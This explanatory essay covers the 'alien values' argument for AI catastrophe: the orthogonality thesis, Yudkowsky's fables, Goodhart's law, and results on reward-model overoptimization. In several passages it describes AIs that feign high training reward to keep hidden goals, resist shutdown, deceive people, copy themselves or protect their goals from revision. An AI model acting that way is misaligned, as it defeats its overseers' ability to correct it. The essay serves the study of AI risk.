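# Alien values in AI doom scenarios: the claim that training leaves an AI with inhuman goals

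## What the claim of alien values says

A squiggle maximizer is a hypothetical artificial intelligence whose only goal is to fill the universe with as many tiny paperclip-shaped molecules as possible. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a reference entry on an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, says such a system would make itself more intelligent to find better ways of making squiggles. It would also keep its goal unchanged, because a system with a different goal would make fewer of them. At some point it might turn the Earth, and then growing regions of space, into squiggle factories. People would die because the factories would use up the resources they need to live. No human wants a universe of squiggles, and the engineers in the story did not want one either.

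The claim of alien values is that AI systems that far surpass humans, if developers build them by today's methods, will probably want something that resembles neither what humans want nor what the developers intended. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares brought the claim to a wide audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They hold that nobody can name the goal in advance, but they are almost certain it will be bad for humans. *IABIED Book Review*, an essay that weighs the book's arguments, explains how both can be true by comparing the situation to a lottery, where someone who has no idea which number will win can still be sure of not holding it. Most of the dispute is about the comparison's two assumptions, that goals humans could live with are about as rare as winning tickets and that training an AI resembles a draw from all the tickets.

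### Goals and training

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. For a student saving up for a trip, the trip is a final goal and the money is an instrumental one. For the squiggle maximizer, squiggles are the final goal and greater intelligence is instrumental. Very different final goals can lead to the same instrumental ones, which is why a goal that sounds harmless may be dangerous. In an example from LessWrong, an AI that wanted only to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, might convert all the matter it could reach into computers to work on it.

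In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Soares defined a superintelligence as an AI "better than the best human at every mental task". The chess program Stockfish beats every human at chess but falls far short of this definition because it can do nothing else. A superintelligence would also have to outdo the best lawyers at law and the best chemists at chemistry.

Developers train a language model rather than writing goals into it. They start with billions of numbers, called weights, set at random, and an automatic procedure called gradient descent adjusts them in very small steps. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a large body of mostly human text. Given the first half of a recipe, for example, it learns to supply a plausible second half. In post-training, the developers push the model towards behaviour they want. They may ask people which of two answers to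 a medical question is better, then adjust the weights to make answers like the preferred one more likely. In both stages, the adjustments depend on the model's output, and they strengthen whatever internal processes produced the good output, whether or not those processes are related to the developers' purpose.

Trouble may then appear under distribution shift, when an AI meets situations that differ from those in training. *IABIED Book Review* describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained an AI on the video game CoinRun, with a coin always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the AI still ran to the end of the level and rarely got the coin. Fetching the coin and running to the end had been the same behaviour in training, so the difference showed only when the coin moved. Soares gave a human example on the podcast Clearer Thinking. A liking for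 sweet and fatty food led our ancestors to eat healthily, but the small gap between what they liked and what was good for them became large when people learned to manufacture Oreos and Doritos. He expects something similar of AI. A system that runs laboratories and factories has far more ways to act on an odd preference than one that can only answer questions in a chat window.

### Four meanings of "no traceable link"

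Scenarios with alien values usually give the AI a goal with no traceable link to its training. That description can mean several things, each requiring different evidence.

Nobody claims that an AI's goal would have no cause in training, though that is the strongest reading of the claim. *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random*, a forum essay, goes about as far in this direction as anyone does. It argues that a sufficiently capable AI that knows it is in training will try to earn the highest reward whatever its goal is, because otherwise training will change it and it will lose the chance to pursue that goal later. An AI that wants paperclips then earns the same reward as an AI that wants anything else, so training does not favour one goal over another. A footnote allows that the goal still has causes, since it may depend on the random numbers with which training began, or lean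 towards goals with short descriptions. In the essay, "random" means that developers cannot steer the outcome towards anything they value.

Calling an AI's goal alien can also mean that nobody could have predicted it beforehand, and Yudkowsky and Soares do assert this. They call the link between an AI's training and what it ends up caring about "complicated, unpredictable to engineers in advance, and possibly not predictable in principle". The economist Robin Hanson quotes the passage in Overcoming Bias' *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* and doubts that training permits no prediction at all. A reader at Overcoming Bias thought this unfair to the book, which on his reading denies only that one can predict the details reliably. Someone who knew the dietary needs of early humans perhaps could not have predicted that they would prefer ice cream to raw bear fat with honey and salt flakes,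 but might well have predicted a liking for fatty, salty and sweet things in general. *And it was surprisingly good*, an essay on the bear fat dish, takes that possibility seriously. The danger from AI depends greatly on which level of detail is unpredictable. Developers who cannot foresee an AI's exact goal, but can foresee that people will flourish under it, have much less to fear.

The claim of alien values allows that someone could explain the AI's goal afterwards, using the training data and the finished system. Yudkowsky and Soares's own examples are easy to explain in hindsight. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on the book's website, they trace the squirrel's urge to hoard nuts to winters that killed squirrels without it, and the human taste for sugar to an environment in which sweet foods tended to be nutritious.

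Lastly, the goal may not resemble what the training was for. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives the example of sucralose. Natural selection favoured people who sought out energy-rich food, and their descendants invented a sweetener with no energy in it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, points out that strange internal mechanisms are not enough to make an AI alien, since human behaviour also comes from a messy mix of circuits and rules of thumb. He would judge how alien an AI is by comparing its overall pattern of behaviour with the human one.

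A goal can be hard to predict and still have a clear explanation. Suppose a company trains an AI tutor on the grades that parents give to lesson transcripts. Years later, to everyone's surprise, a far more capable version wants as many transcripts as possible in which a pupil types three exclamation marks in a row, even if no pupil is actually involved. An engineer searches the old data and finds that children typed exclamation marks when they had just understood something, that parents graded those lessons highly, and that no other feature of the transcripts was so consistently associated with high grades. She removes the pattern and retrains the system, and the goal does not return, which supports her explanation. Beforehand, though, the exclamation marks were one of thousands of regularities in the data, and nothing indicated that the system would come to want them in particular.

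Suppose instead that she trains the system twice on identical data, starting from different random weights, and only one run produces the exclamation marks. The goal still has a cause, but the only account of why the runs differed may be the complete record of the arithmetic, which no person could use as an explanation.

Goals can also be foreseeable and still differ from what the developers wanted. The data used to train chatbots fit "do what makes people say you are being helpful" just as well as "do what is really helpful", and Yudkowsky and Soares hold that current systems have learned to seek approval, as theorists had predicted for decades. A catastrophe of the kind they describe requires a goal that leaves humans out and that developers fail to foresee. Explaining the goal afterwards would not help if the first system to show it were already strong enough to act on it, although explaining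 odd goals in weaker systems might improve later predictions.

### The argument in four premises

Carlsmith reconstructs the book's argument as a short chain, from strange drives, through a superintelligence that gets what it wants, to a world without value. For following the disputes it helps to divide the argument a little differently:

1. Training leaves goals open. Many different final goals would produce the behaviour that training rewards, and developers have no reliable way of choosing among them.
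2. Most of the goals that fit are inhuman. They give no weight to people or to anything that people value.
3. Nearly human goals fail too. If an AI's values lack or distort even a part of human values, the world that scores highest by its values is close to worthless by ours.
4. A superintelligence will optimize hard. It will search a vast range of options for the one that best serves its goals, and will be able to carry that option out.

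If all four hold, a superintelligence that developers build by today's methods will probably bring about a world that humans would find worthless.

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use an AI trained to paint a barn red to illustrate how the same training could produce different goals. The AI might come to prefer smooth, regular arm movements, approving looks from the owner, or bright colours. Any of these preferences would produce a red barn, but they would lead to quite different behaviour in an AI with more power and other things to do.

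Training might leave open only which of several decent goals an AI acquires, much as a good upbringing leaves open whether a child becomes a nurse or a teacher. Carlsmith gives a reason to take this possibility seriously: pre-training on human text probably gives a model concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, which makes those concepts more likely to structure its motives. So one can accept premise 1, that more than one goal fits the training, and reject premise 2, that most of the goals that fit are inhuman. The reverse is not possible, because premise 2 presupposes premise 1. Someone who accepts both premises still needs a step from "most goals" to "probably this AI's goal". That step is known as a counting argument, and it is disputed.

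Premise 3 is independent of the first two. It is a claim about values and extreme optimization, and its truth doesn't depend on whether anyone ever trains an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares also treat it separately. In *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, a note on the fictional AI in their book, they explain that they argue in one chapter that an AI's preferences will be weird and at least slightly different from what anyone intended, and in the next that such small differences are enough for the AI to prefer a world without us. If a critic refuted premise 2 by showing that AIs will have largely human goals, the argument could therefore still be made from goals that are only slightly off. Carlsmith sets out this broader version, in which the AI's motivations merely "aren't exactly right", and treats the worry about alien drives as a special case of it. Showing that near misses are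 tolerable would not be a full answer either, because a critic would still have to address the squiggle maximizer.

Either way, the argument depends on premise 4, which combines the ability to remake the world with an inclination to aim at some long-term state of it. People who take superintelligence seriously dispute the ability less. An essay in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) says that if an extremely powerful mind is around, what it wants is probably what will happen. But Carlsmith argues that a system could have the ability without the inclination. He grants that current methods are likely to produce motivations that aren't exactly right, and that extreme optimization for such values would leave a world of roughly no value to humans. He denies that developers have to build systems that optimize for the long term. He thinks an AI that follows instructions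 and rejects any option to seize power could have fairly strange motives and still be safe. This only partly reassures him, because he also thinks it "extremely dangerous" to rely on strange drives to keep a smarter-than-human AI from seeking power.

### Other stories about dangerous AI

Several other accounts of AI catastrophe resemble this one but give the AI a different motive. An AI that wants reward pursues the signal its developers used in training, so its goal is easy to trace. An AI that deceives people or evades shutdown to finish its task has a motive that is clear from its instructions. An AI that obeys an order too literally has the goal its user stated but misinterprets it, as genies do in folk tales. This problem is the subject of Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026). An AI that hates humans cares what happens to them, whereas an AI with alien values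 would harm them as people harm orangutans, in a comparison that AI Frontiers reports from the book. Hardly anyone bears orangutans ill will, but people clear their forests because they want the land.

Many readers took the paperclip story to be about literal obedience, with a factory owner who orders paperclips and gets too many. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky has since said he meant that the humans gave the AI some other goal, and its internal processes settled on one that looks arbitrary from the outside. The distinction also matters for interpreting the evidence. Soon after the book appeared, Carlsmith reviewed the known cases of AI systems that deceived people, resisted shutdown or tried to copy themselves elsewhere. He found that they were mostly pursuing the task itself, a goal clear from the prompt or a human-like aim such as harmlessness, or had adopted a recognizable human persona;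 some may have developed power or survival as a goal in itself. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a goal that seemed alien, but said this could change quickly.

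## The space of possible minds, 2007 to 2014

The argument that an AI could have alien goals is older than the systems whose misbehaviour Carlsmith reviewed. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it before capable language models existed, starting from the more general question of what kinds of mind could exist. The philosopher Aaron Sloman had already written about the structure of the space of possible minds in a 1984 paper, which *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) discusses at the start. Yampolskiy treats every mind as a piece of software and argues that there are infinitely many.

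### Humans as a dot on the map

*Mind design space*, an entry in LessWrong's reference pages, lists some of the many things people can assume about a stranger: emotions such as anger and sadness, the usual senses and the ability to speak a language. Humans share these traits because they have a common evolutionary history, and a mind with another origin might have none of them.

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* describes a map of possible minds on which all humans fit into a tiny dot. A region around the dot contains minds that may be much smarter than ours but that we would still recognize as people, and a larger region around that contains everything such people might grow into. The rest of the map contains all other possible minds, including AIs that resemble nothing a human could become. He argues that humans form a natural group because they share a brain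 architecture, whereas the word "AI" is about as informative as a word for everything that isn't a duck. He therefore calls it a trick question when people ask him what AIs will be like.

Yudkowsky supports this with arithmetic. A trillion bits allow about 2 to the power of a trillion different specifications. Each mind specified within that limit is a chance for a claim about all such minds to be false, or for a claim that at least one does a certain thing to be true. He concludes that we should resist saying either that all minds do something or that no minds do. The figure measures only how much room there is for exceptions. Some generalizations hold by logic however many minds there are, and the size of the space doesn't indicate how common any trait is.

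He thinks people generalize anyway because they imagine themselves in the other mind's place. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) borrows his example of old science fiction magazine covers that showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, as if a giant insect with a separate evolutionary history would find human women attractive. Bostrom adds that an AI could be stranger than the insect. An evolved creature would probably care about food, injury or offspring, and a social one perhaps about its reputation, but an AI need not care about any of these.

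Anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's warning must give up both the claim that every sufficiently intelligent mind is kind and the pessimists' claim that every AI will want something inhuman. He recommends explaining a mind's behavior by how it was made, which for an AI means looking at the method that produced it.

### The Pebblesorters

Later in 2008 Yudkowsky published a fable, *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps*, about a species that cares above all about piling pebbles into correct heaps and scattering incorrect ones. The Pebblesorters cannot explain what makes a heap correct, and the story never states the rule, but a reader can work out that a heap is correct if its number of pebbles is prime. The Pebblesorters built heaps of 23 and 29 from early on. A leader named Biko once declared a heap of 91 (7 × 13) correct, and his followers built many more, until later generations saw that 91 was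 wrong. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1957 (19 × 103), which ended when a philosopher placed a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19.

The Pebblesorters are about to build self-improving AIs. A few of them, the Heap Relativists, warn that an AI might decide that heaps of 8 are correct. Most Pebblesorters find this too silly to discuss. They argue that fish build no heaps, their own nearest evolutionary cousins manage heaps of 2 or 3, and educated civilizations have come to agree about ever larger heaps, so a mind with a brain the size of a planet would surely see which heaps were correct. Even if Biko had built an AI to make heaps of 91, they think, it would have grown smart enough to notice the mistake and rewrite its goal.

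This is wrong, because a superintelligence could work out the rule about primes and still have no interest in heaps. The standard looks arbitrary from outside, but it is so obvious to the Pebblesorters that they consider caring about it part of being intelligent. Yudkowsky wants readers to suspect that they make the same mistake when they expect a very intelligent AI to see that it should not kill people. The relativists are also mistaken, at least about heaps, because the Pebblesorters' disputes do have right answers, since 91 is composite whatever anyone thinks.

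The fable's case rests partly on stipulation, though. Sorting pebbles has no evident use to the Pebblesorters, while much of human morality concerns harm and cooperation, which other social beings would have reasons of their own to care about. The Pebblesorters also build their AI in a peculiar way, combining algorithms at random until some kind of intelligence emerges. An AI that learned from centuries of records of which heaps they admired and which they scattered might well learn the rule, and possibly come to care about it. The fable is a good reply to the view that intelligence alone brings the right goals, but it doesn't cover AIs that learn from their makers.

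### The orthogonality thesis

Philosophers now discuss the idea in the form Bostrom gave it. He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point is a possible agent. According to his orthogonality thesis, an agent could in principle combine "more or less any level of intelligence" with "more or less any final goal". An extremely intelligent AI might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi forever.

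The thesis is narrower than it may sound, because Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental reasoning, or skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way except when it falls on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thought such a preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, since the man could still be excellent at planning, and an agent's power comes from that kind of ability.

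The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid, and could modify itself, might not stay intelligent for long. "In principle" is the more important qualification. Bostrom explains in a footnote that the thesis is about what is logically possible. In practice, he says, even people who knew how to build a superintelligence might find it hard to give it an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans.

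Bostrom argues that a sufficiently intelligent agent wouldn't necessarily discover what is good and be moved to act on it. The philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone without a desire supports this, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. Even if moral beliefs could motivate an agent by themselves, a stronger desire might override them. An agent might also become arbitrarily intelligent without ever forming beliefs of the motivating kind, or be so alien that it had nothing like beliefs and desires. Even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational agent, a superintelligence might lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

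Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis. He first asks whether superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. One of his examples is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that is too demanding to build. Its designer can specify any reward, and the agent pursues it as well as possible. Armstrong argues that physically possible agents could have arbitrary goals too.

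### Three ways to predict an AI's goals

Bostrom did not conclude that an AI's behaviour would be unpredictable. He describes three ways in which someone might foresee it.

First, if the designers can build an AI that stably pursues the goal they choose, anyone who knows who they are and what they want can predict something about the AI before it exists.

An AI might also inherit its motives from a human. Bostrom considers a whole brain emulation, a software copy of a particular human brain detailed enough to think as the original did. The copy might keep the person's motives, and might keep some of them even after engineers made it superintelligent. He advises caution because the copying or the later enhancement could corrupt the person's values.

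The last way to predict an AI's behavior doesn't require knowing its final goal. It relies on what Bostrom calls convergent instrumental reasons, which lead very different agents to share instrumental goals. He lists survival, keeping the same final goal, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Even a modest final goal can lead an AI to keep using resources. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then go on using resources to check the count, as long as it had nothing better to do and lost nothing it valued by checking. These predictions cover the aims an agent will adopt along the way, but not what it ultimately wants or exactly what it will do. They also have exceptions. Bostrom mentions that an agent might change its own final goal to make its promises credible to a trading partner who could inspect its goals.

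Design and inheritance matter most for the claim of alien values, because each could make an AI's final goals human or at least chosen by humans. Bostrom was doubtful about design, arguing that an AI with a simple goal such as calculating pi would probably be technically easier to build than one with human-like values. This is very plausible if programmers write the goal themselves, because a short program can define the digits of pi, while nobody has written down a definition of human welfare that covers every case. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought his case to a much larger audience. John Danaher, who reviewed the book in a series of blog posts, saw little difference between its defence of orthogonality and the one in Bostrom's earlier article (*Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, 2014).

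The point about simple goals applies less clearly to other ways of building AI. The opposite is true of an emulation, because a faithful copy of a human brain comes with human values, and engineers would have to do extra work to make it care only about pi. When developers train an AI, the data and the training procedure determine which goals are easy to learn, and a goal with a short definition is not always one of them.

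### From possible to likely

The orthogonality thesis does not specify how likely any goal is. Almost all possible thousand-character sequences are gibberish, yet most emails make sense, while a cat walking across the same keyboard will almost certainly type nonsense. The likelihood of a sensible message depends on the process that selects it from the possible sequences. Likewise, the thesis is consistent with a training method that gives AIs humane goals 99 times out of 100, and with one that does so once in a million attempts.

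Humans occupy a dot on the map of possible minds, but the size of that dot would be the probability of building a humanlike mind only if engineers picked minds evenly from the whole map, which they don't. They might try to build a humanlike mind and miss. That is a different worry, and its seriousness depends on how much a near miss matters, a question Yudkowsky addressed in 2009 in *Value is Fragile*.

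Several critics accuse defenders of the thesis of blurring this difference. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel agrees with Bostrom and Yudkowsky that superintelligence may arrive soon after human-level AI and be vastly more capable than people. But in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), he objects that they often treat formal arguments that disaster is possible as showing that it is likely. He also thinks they mistake the dangers of one design, an AI that maximizes a reward, for dangers of AI in general. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts Bostrom's original arguments against the idea that AI is guaranteed to behave morally. But it argues that a later switch to a stronger thesis makes hostile AI seem more probable than the arguments warrant.

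The charge is fair against anyone who cites orthogonality as evidence that AIs will be hostile, but only partly fair against Bostrom. In a footnote he separates what is possible from what is practical, and his remark that simple goals are easier to build gives a reason to think them more likely. When he writes in the 2014 book that the first superintelligence "could easily have non-anthropomorphic final goals", the word "easily" depends on that reason or on some other fact about how people build AIs. Later writers tried to get from possible to likely by using probability measures over goals. Orthogonality does establish that a developer can't cite an AI's intelligence as grounds for trusting it.

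### Would a superintelligence reconsider its goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise a different objection. They reduce the usual argument for catastrophe to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both but think "intelligence" means something different in each, in which case the conclusion does not follow. In the first it means general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities raised to a higher level, while in the second it means only the instrumental ability to achieve a given goal.

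Müller and Cannon argue that using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout doesn't help. People with general intelligence can reflect on their goals, sometimes on ethical grounds, and revise them. Someone raised to count grains of sand could come to doubt that this was a good way to spend a life, and a superintelligence could presumably do the same. If intelligence is purely instrumental, the danger is hard to explain. Chess and Go programs already play far better than any human and threaten nobody, because they never consider anything outside the game. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to realize that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that a system that can so easily step outside the game could not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

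The mathematician Olle Häggström replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence could think about its final goals, and leaves open how often it would. But he argues that it would judge any new goal by its current one. An AI that wants paperclips would judge a switch to preserving ecosystems by the number of paperclips it led to, and so would usually keep its goal, as the squiggle maximizer does. In an exception he describes, a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first AI changes its goal, and offers to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it agrees. The first AI then changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

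Häggström also answers the charge of arbitrariness. The Go program can consider the claim that killing all humans would be bad, other things being equal. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim is false, and greater intelligence would help the program reject it, just as it helps people reject the idea that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "causes suffering", the program may agree that the claim is true and carry on, because it doesn't care about suffering.

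That leaves the possibility that "bad" refers to something objective. Häggström says this would save people only if an objective morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and anyone who learns it is moved to obey it. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström doubts that they are all true but gives the combination some probability, and he admits that his reasoning is partly circular because it assumes that an AI can have a stable goal like making paperclips. An objective morality also wouldn't necessarily favour human survival. Bostrom considers the case in which only pleasure matters, where a superintelligence might have moral reasons to turn human bodies into something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

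Häggström's reply works well for an AI with one clear goal. It shows why reflection need not lead such an AI towards morality, and Müller and Cannon give no reason to think it would unless something like Häggström's three conditions holds. The reply is weaker for an agent with several vague and conflicting goals, which has no single standard by which to judge a change to them. Humans are like this, and Bostrom suggests that we often let our values drift because we don't know precisely what they are. If training produces AIs with a similar mixture of goals, those goals may well change as the AIs think, and the result will depend on the initial mixture.

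### What inheritance left open

Bostrom's idea of inheritance is important for understanding the starting mixture. He states it for an AI made directly from a human template, and his article does not discuss machines that learn from human writing. But he expects an emulation to have human motives because its goals would come from a human source, and in a weaker form this reasoning also applies to a system that learns from what people have written. The orthogonality thesis allows for an AI that inherits much of what humans want, even though a mind of equal intelligence could have countless other goals.

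A brain scan would copy the mechanisms that make a person want things, whereas text mostly records what those mechanisms led people to say and do. Someone can read a stamp collector's diaries and learn which stamps he wanted and why, without coming to want stamps. A system that learns from text could similarly learn about human goals in detail without adopting them. Even if it did adopt some, Bostrom's caution about later enhancement would apply to any further training.

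## Nearly human values under extreme optimization, 2009 to 2025

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that it would not be enough for an AI to adopt most of what humans want. He thinks that human value has several parts, and that more than one of them is so important that losing it alone would make the future worthless, even if all the others survived. This is premise 3 of the argument for alien values.

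His main example is boredom, the human desire not to do the same thing over and over. He imagines a mind that has nearly all of human morality but lacks boredom. It finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time. Suppose the best possible hour is worth 100 points to this mind and the next best is worth 99. A human would happily give up one point for a change, and would see little value in the thousandth repetition. The mind without boredom never does anything else, because it would lose at least a point each time.

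Yudkowsky gives two more examples. A mind might value the feelings humans enjoy but not what those feelings are about, so it would feel it had helped a friend without helping anyone. Another might make real discoveries but place no value on experience, so nobody would be there to enjoy them. He admits he doesn't know whether the second case is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

Yudkowsky argues that a mind can succeed without human boredom. An agent that never tried anything new would miss better options, but an efficient one explores for a while and then spends most of its time on the best option it has found. Humans want novelty for its own sake because natural selection turned a useful means into a final goal, and he sees no reason to expect the same of other minds. He would welcome a future that doesn't look human, such as a galactic civilization of strange beings whose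 pleasures he couldn't begin to understand, but he thinks even that depends on someone who values variety and strangeness bringing it about.

The essay is more a conclusion than a full argument, and Yudkowsky says it relies on about three quarters of his earlier blog posts. Its examples make it plausible that omitting some human values would be ruinous if a mind always takes the best option by its own values. He allows that other omissions would do less damage, and the examples do not show how often training would produce a ruinous one.

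### Why the top-scoring option can be a bad one

The saltier soups in a canteen may well taste better, and someone who chose the saltiest of five would probably eat a decent lunch. However, the saltiest of all possible soups is brine. The rule "saltier is better" is nearly right for ordinary soups but fails when the options extend far beyond them.

Economists know this problem as Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four versions of it in 2018. In the regressional version, the measure is an imperfect guide to the goal, so the option with the highest score is usually somewhat worse than its score suggests. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes two others. Causal Goodhart occurs when the measure and the goal are correlated but raising one doesn't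 raise the other, and adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone games the measure. The soup is a case of the fourth version, extremal Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents, explains that strong optimization moves the choice out of the range where the measure and the goal are correlated and into one where they may behave very differently. It describes this version as especially worrying because the change can be sharp and come with little warning.

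In the argument about AI, the AI's values correspond to the measure and human values to the goal. A mind without boredom would agree with humans about most choices people face today, because people cannot repeat a perfect hour forever. The disagreement would become important once the mind was able to repeat one.

### Leaving out an attribute

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalized the worry about missing values as a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Economists study a similar problem, in which a principal rewards an agent for what she can measure and the agent neglects the rest. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also draws this parallel.

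Their model world has several attributes, and the human always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The human gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of the attributes. The robot keeps changing the world to raise its score on that goal, either until it reaches the highest achievable score or, if there is no maximum, without limit.

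Their first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the robot's goal will be at its minimum. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in its goal, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

A world with some attributes at their floors might still be fairly good, but a further theorem gives the conditions under which it isn't. For any level of human utility, however low, the robot will eventually push the human below it if a missing attribute has a low enough floor, whatever method the robot uses to optimize. This holds if and only if, for every level of utility, the achievable states that are at least that good form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, changing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell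 show that this condition is met, for example, when attributes contribute separately to both value and cost, the cost of a further unit never shrinks towards zero, and the value of a further unit relative to its cost falls towards zero.

They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, *A* + *B* + *C* + *D*, and limited attention means *A*² + *B*² + *C*² + *D*² can't exceed 100. The designers can measure revenue easily and engagement with some effort, so they tell the system to maximize only those two. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls as the system takes resources away from diversity and well-being.

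How bad the outcome is depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best possible arrangement gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. A system that optimizes only revenue and engagement gives each of them about 7.1 and leaves the others at zero, for a total of about 14.1. The designers lose about 30 per cent, which is not catastrophic. But if value is the product of the four attributes instead of their sum, so that each is worthless without the others, the best arrangement is worth 625 and the system's choice is worth nothing. Yudkowsky's examples assume that human value is more like the product, at least in some of its parts, so that a universe of discoveries with nobody to enjoy them would be worth nothing.

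In the same toy world, a distorted value can be much less harmful than a missing one. A system that includes all four attributes but counts revenue double would still reach a total of about 18.9 out of 20. This is because the limit on resources is curved, so each further gain in one attribute takes more away from the others. If the limit were simply *A* + *B* + *C* + *D* ≤ 20, a system that valued revenue just 1 per cent more than the rest would put everything into revenue. The total would still be 20, but if value were the product of the attributes rather than their sum, it would fall to zero. The loss therefore depends on the resource limit and on how the attributes combine, as well as on the size of the error.

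Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe ways to avoid this problem. If the robot leaves every unmentioned attribute exactly as it was, any improvement as measured by its goal is a real improvement, but it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting many attributes that nobody has listed. Alternatively, the human can revise the goal at regular intervals, each time naming the attributes that currently matter most at the margin. For this to work, the robot must not waste resources, must change the world slowly enough for the human to keep up, and must not interfere with the revisions. Bostrom and Häggström expect an AI to protect its current goal, which would violate the last condition.

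The theorem holds in a simplified world, but its bearing on extinction is less certain. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that neither the theorem's paper nor other well-known work on Goodhart's law directly addresses which models would be informative about such extreme outcomes.

### When errors are extreme

Other results concern values that contain random errors instead of omissions. Suppose that an option's score is its true value plus an independent error, and that both follow bell curves of equal width centred on zero. On average, an option's true value is then half its score, so one that scores 10 is worth 5 and one that scores 20 is worth 10. Searching harder always helps, but the expected gain in true value is smaller than the gain in score.

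This changes if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Wealth has a heavy tail, with some people a hundred thousand times richer than average, while height has a light tail, with nobody ten times as tall as average. If true value varied like height and errors varied like wealth, an enormous score would almost certainly be due to an enormous error, and the option with that score might be no better than one picked at random.

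Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, applied this to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this form of post-training, a language model learns to give answers that score highly with a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. Because the reward model makes mistakes, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty is based on the KL divergence, which measures how much the new model's output probabilities differ from the original's. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward model's errors have light tails, loosening this penalty enough can make the best-scoring model arbitrarily useful. If the errors have heavy tails, some models can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original. Such a model can give ordinary answers almost all the time and, very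 rarely, an answer that the reward model hugely overrates. This greatly raises the average reward but hardly changes the model's overall behaviour, so the penalty stays small.

Kwa and colleagues also measured the errors of reward models and found them consistent with light tails. This is reassuring for the models they tested, but they warn that heavy tails are common in the real world and that future reward sources may have them.

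El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where too much optimization is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, where it does harm. Premise 3 depends on the strong law, because useless optimization would be a disappointment but not a disaster. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which law applies, and that long tails favour harm. Earlier formal work assumed that this discrepancy was independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*. They find that dependence does not change the kind of effect if the goal and the discrepancy both have light tails, but they construct a case with a heavy-tailed discrepancy in which over-optimization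 does occur. These theorems are hard to apply to a superintelligence because nobody knows what the tail of its errors would look like across all the worlds it could create.

### Measuring over-optimization in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models of the GPT-3 family. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Then they optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and checked how the gold model scored the results.

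They optimized using reinforcement learning and best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers to the same request and only the one that the proxy scores highest is kept. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

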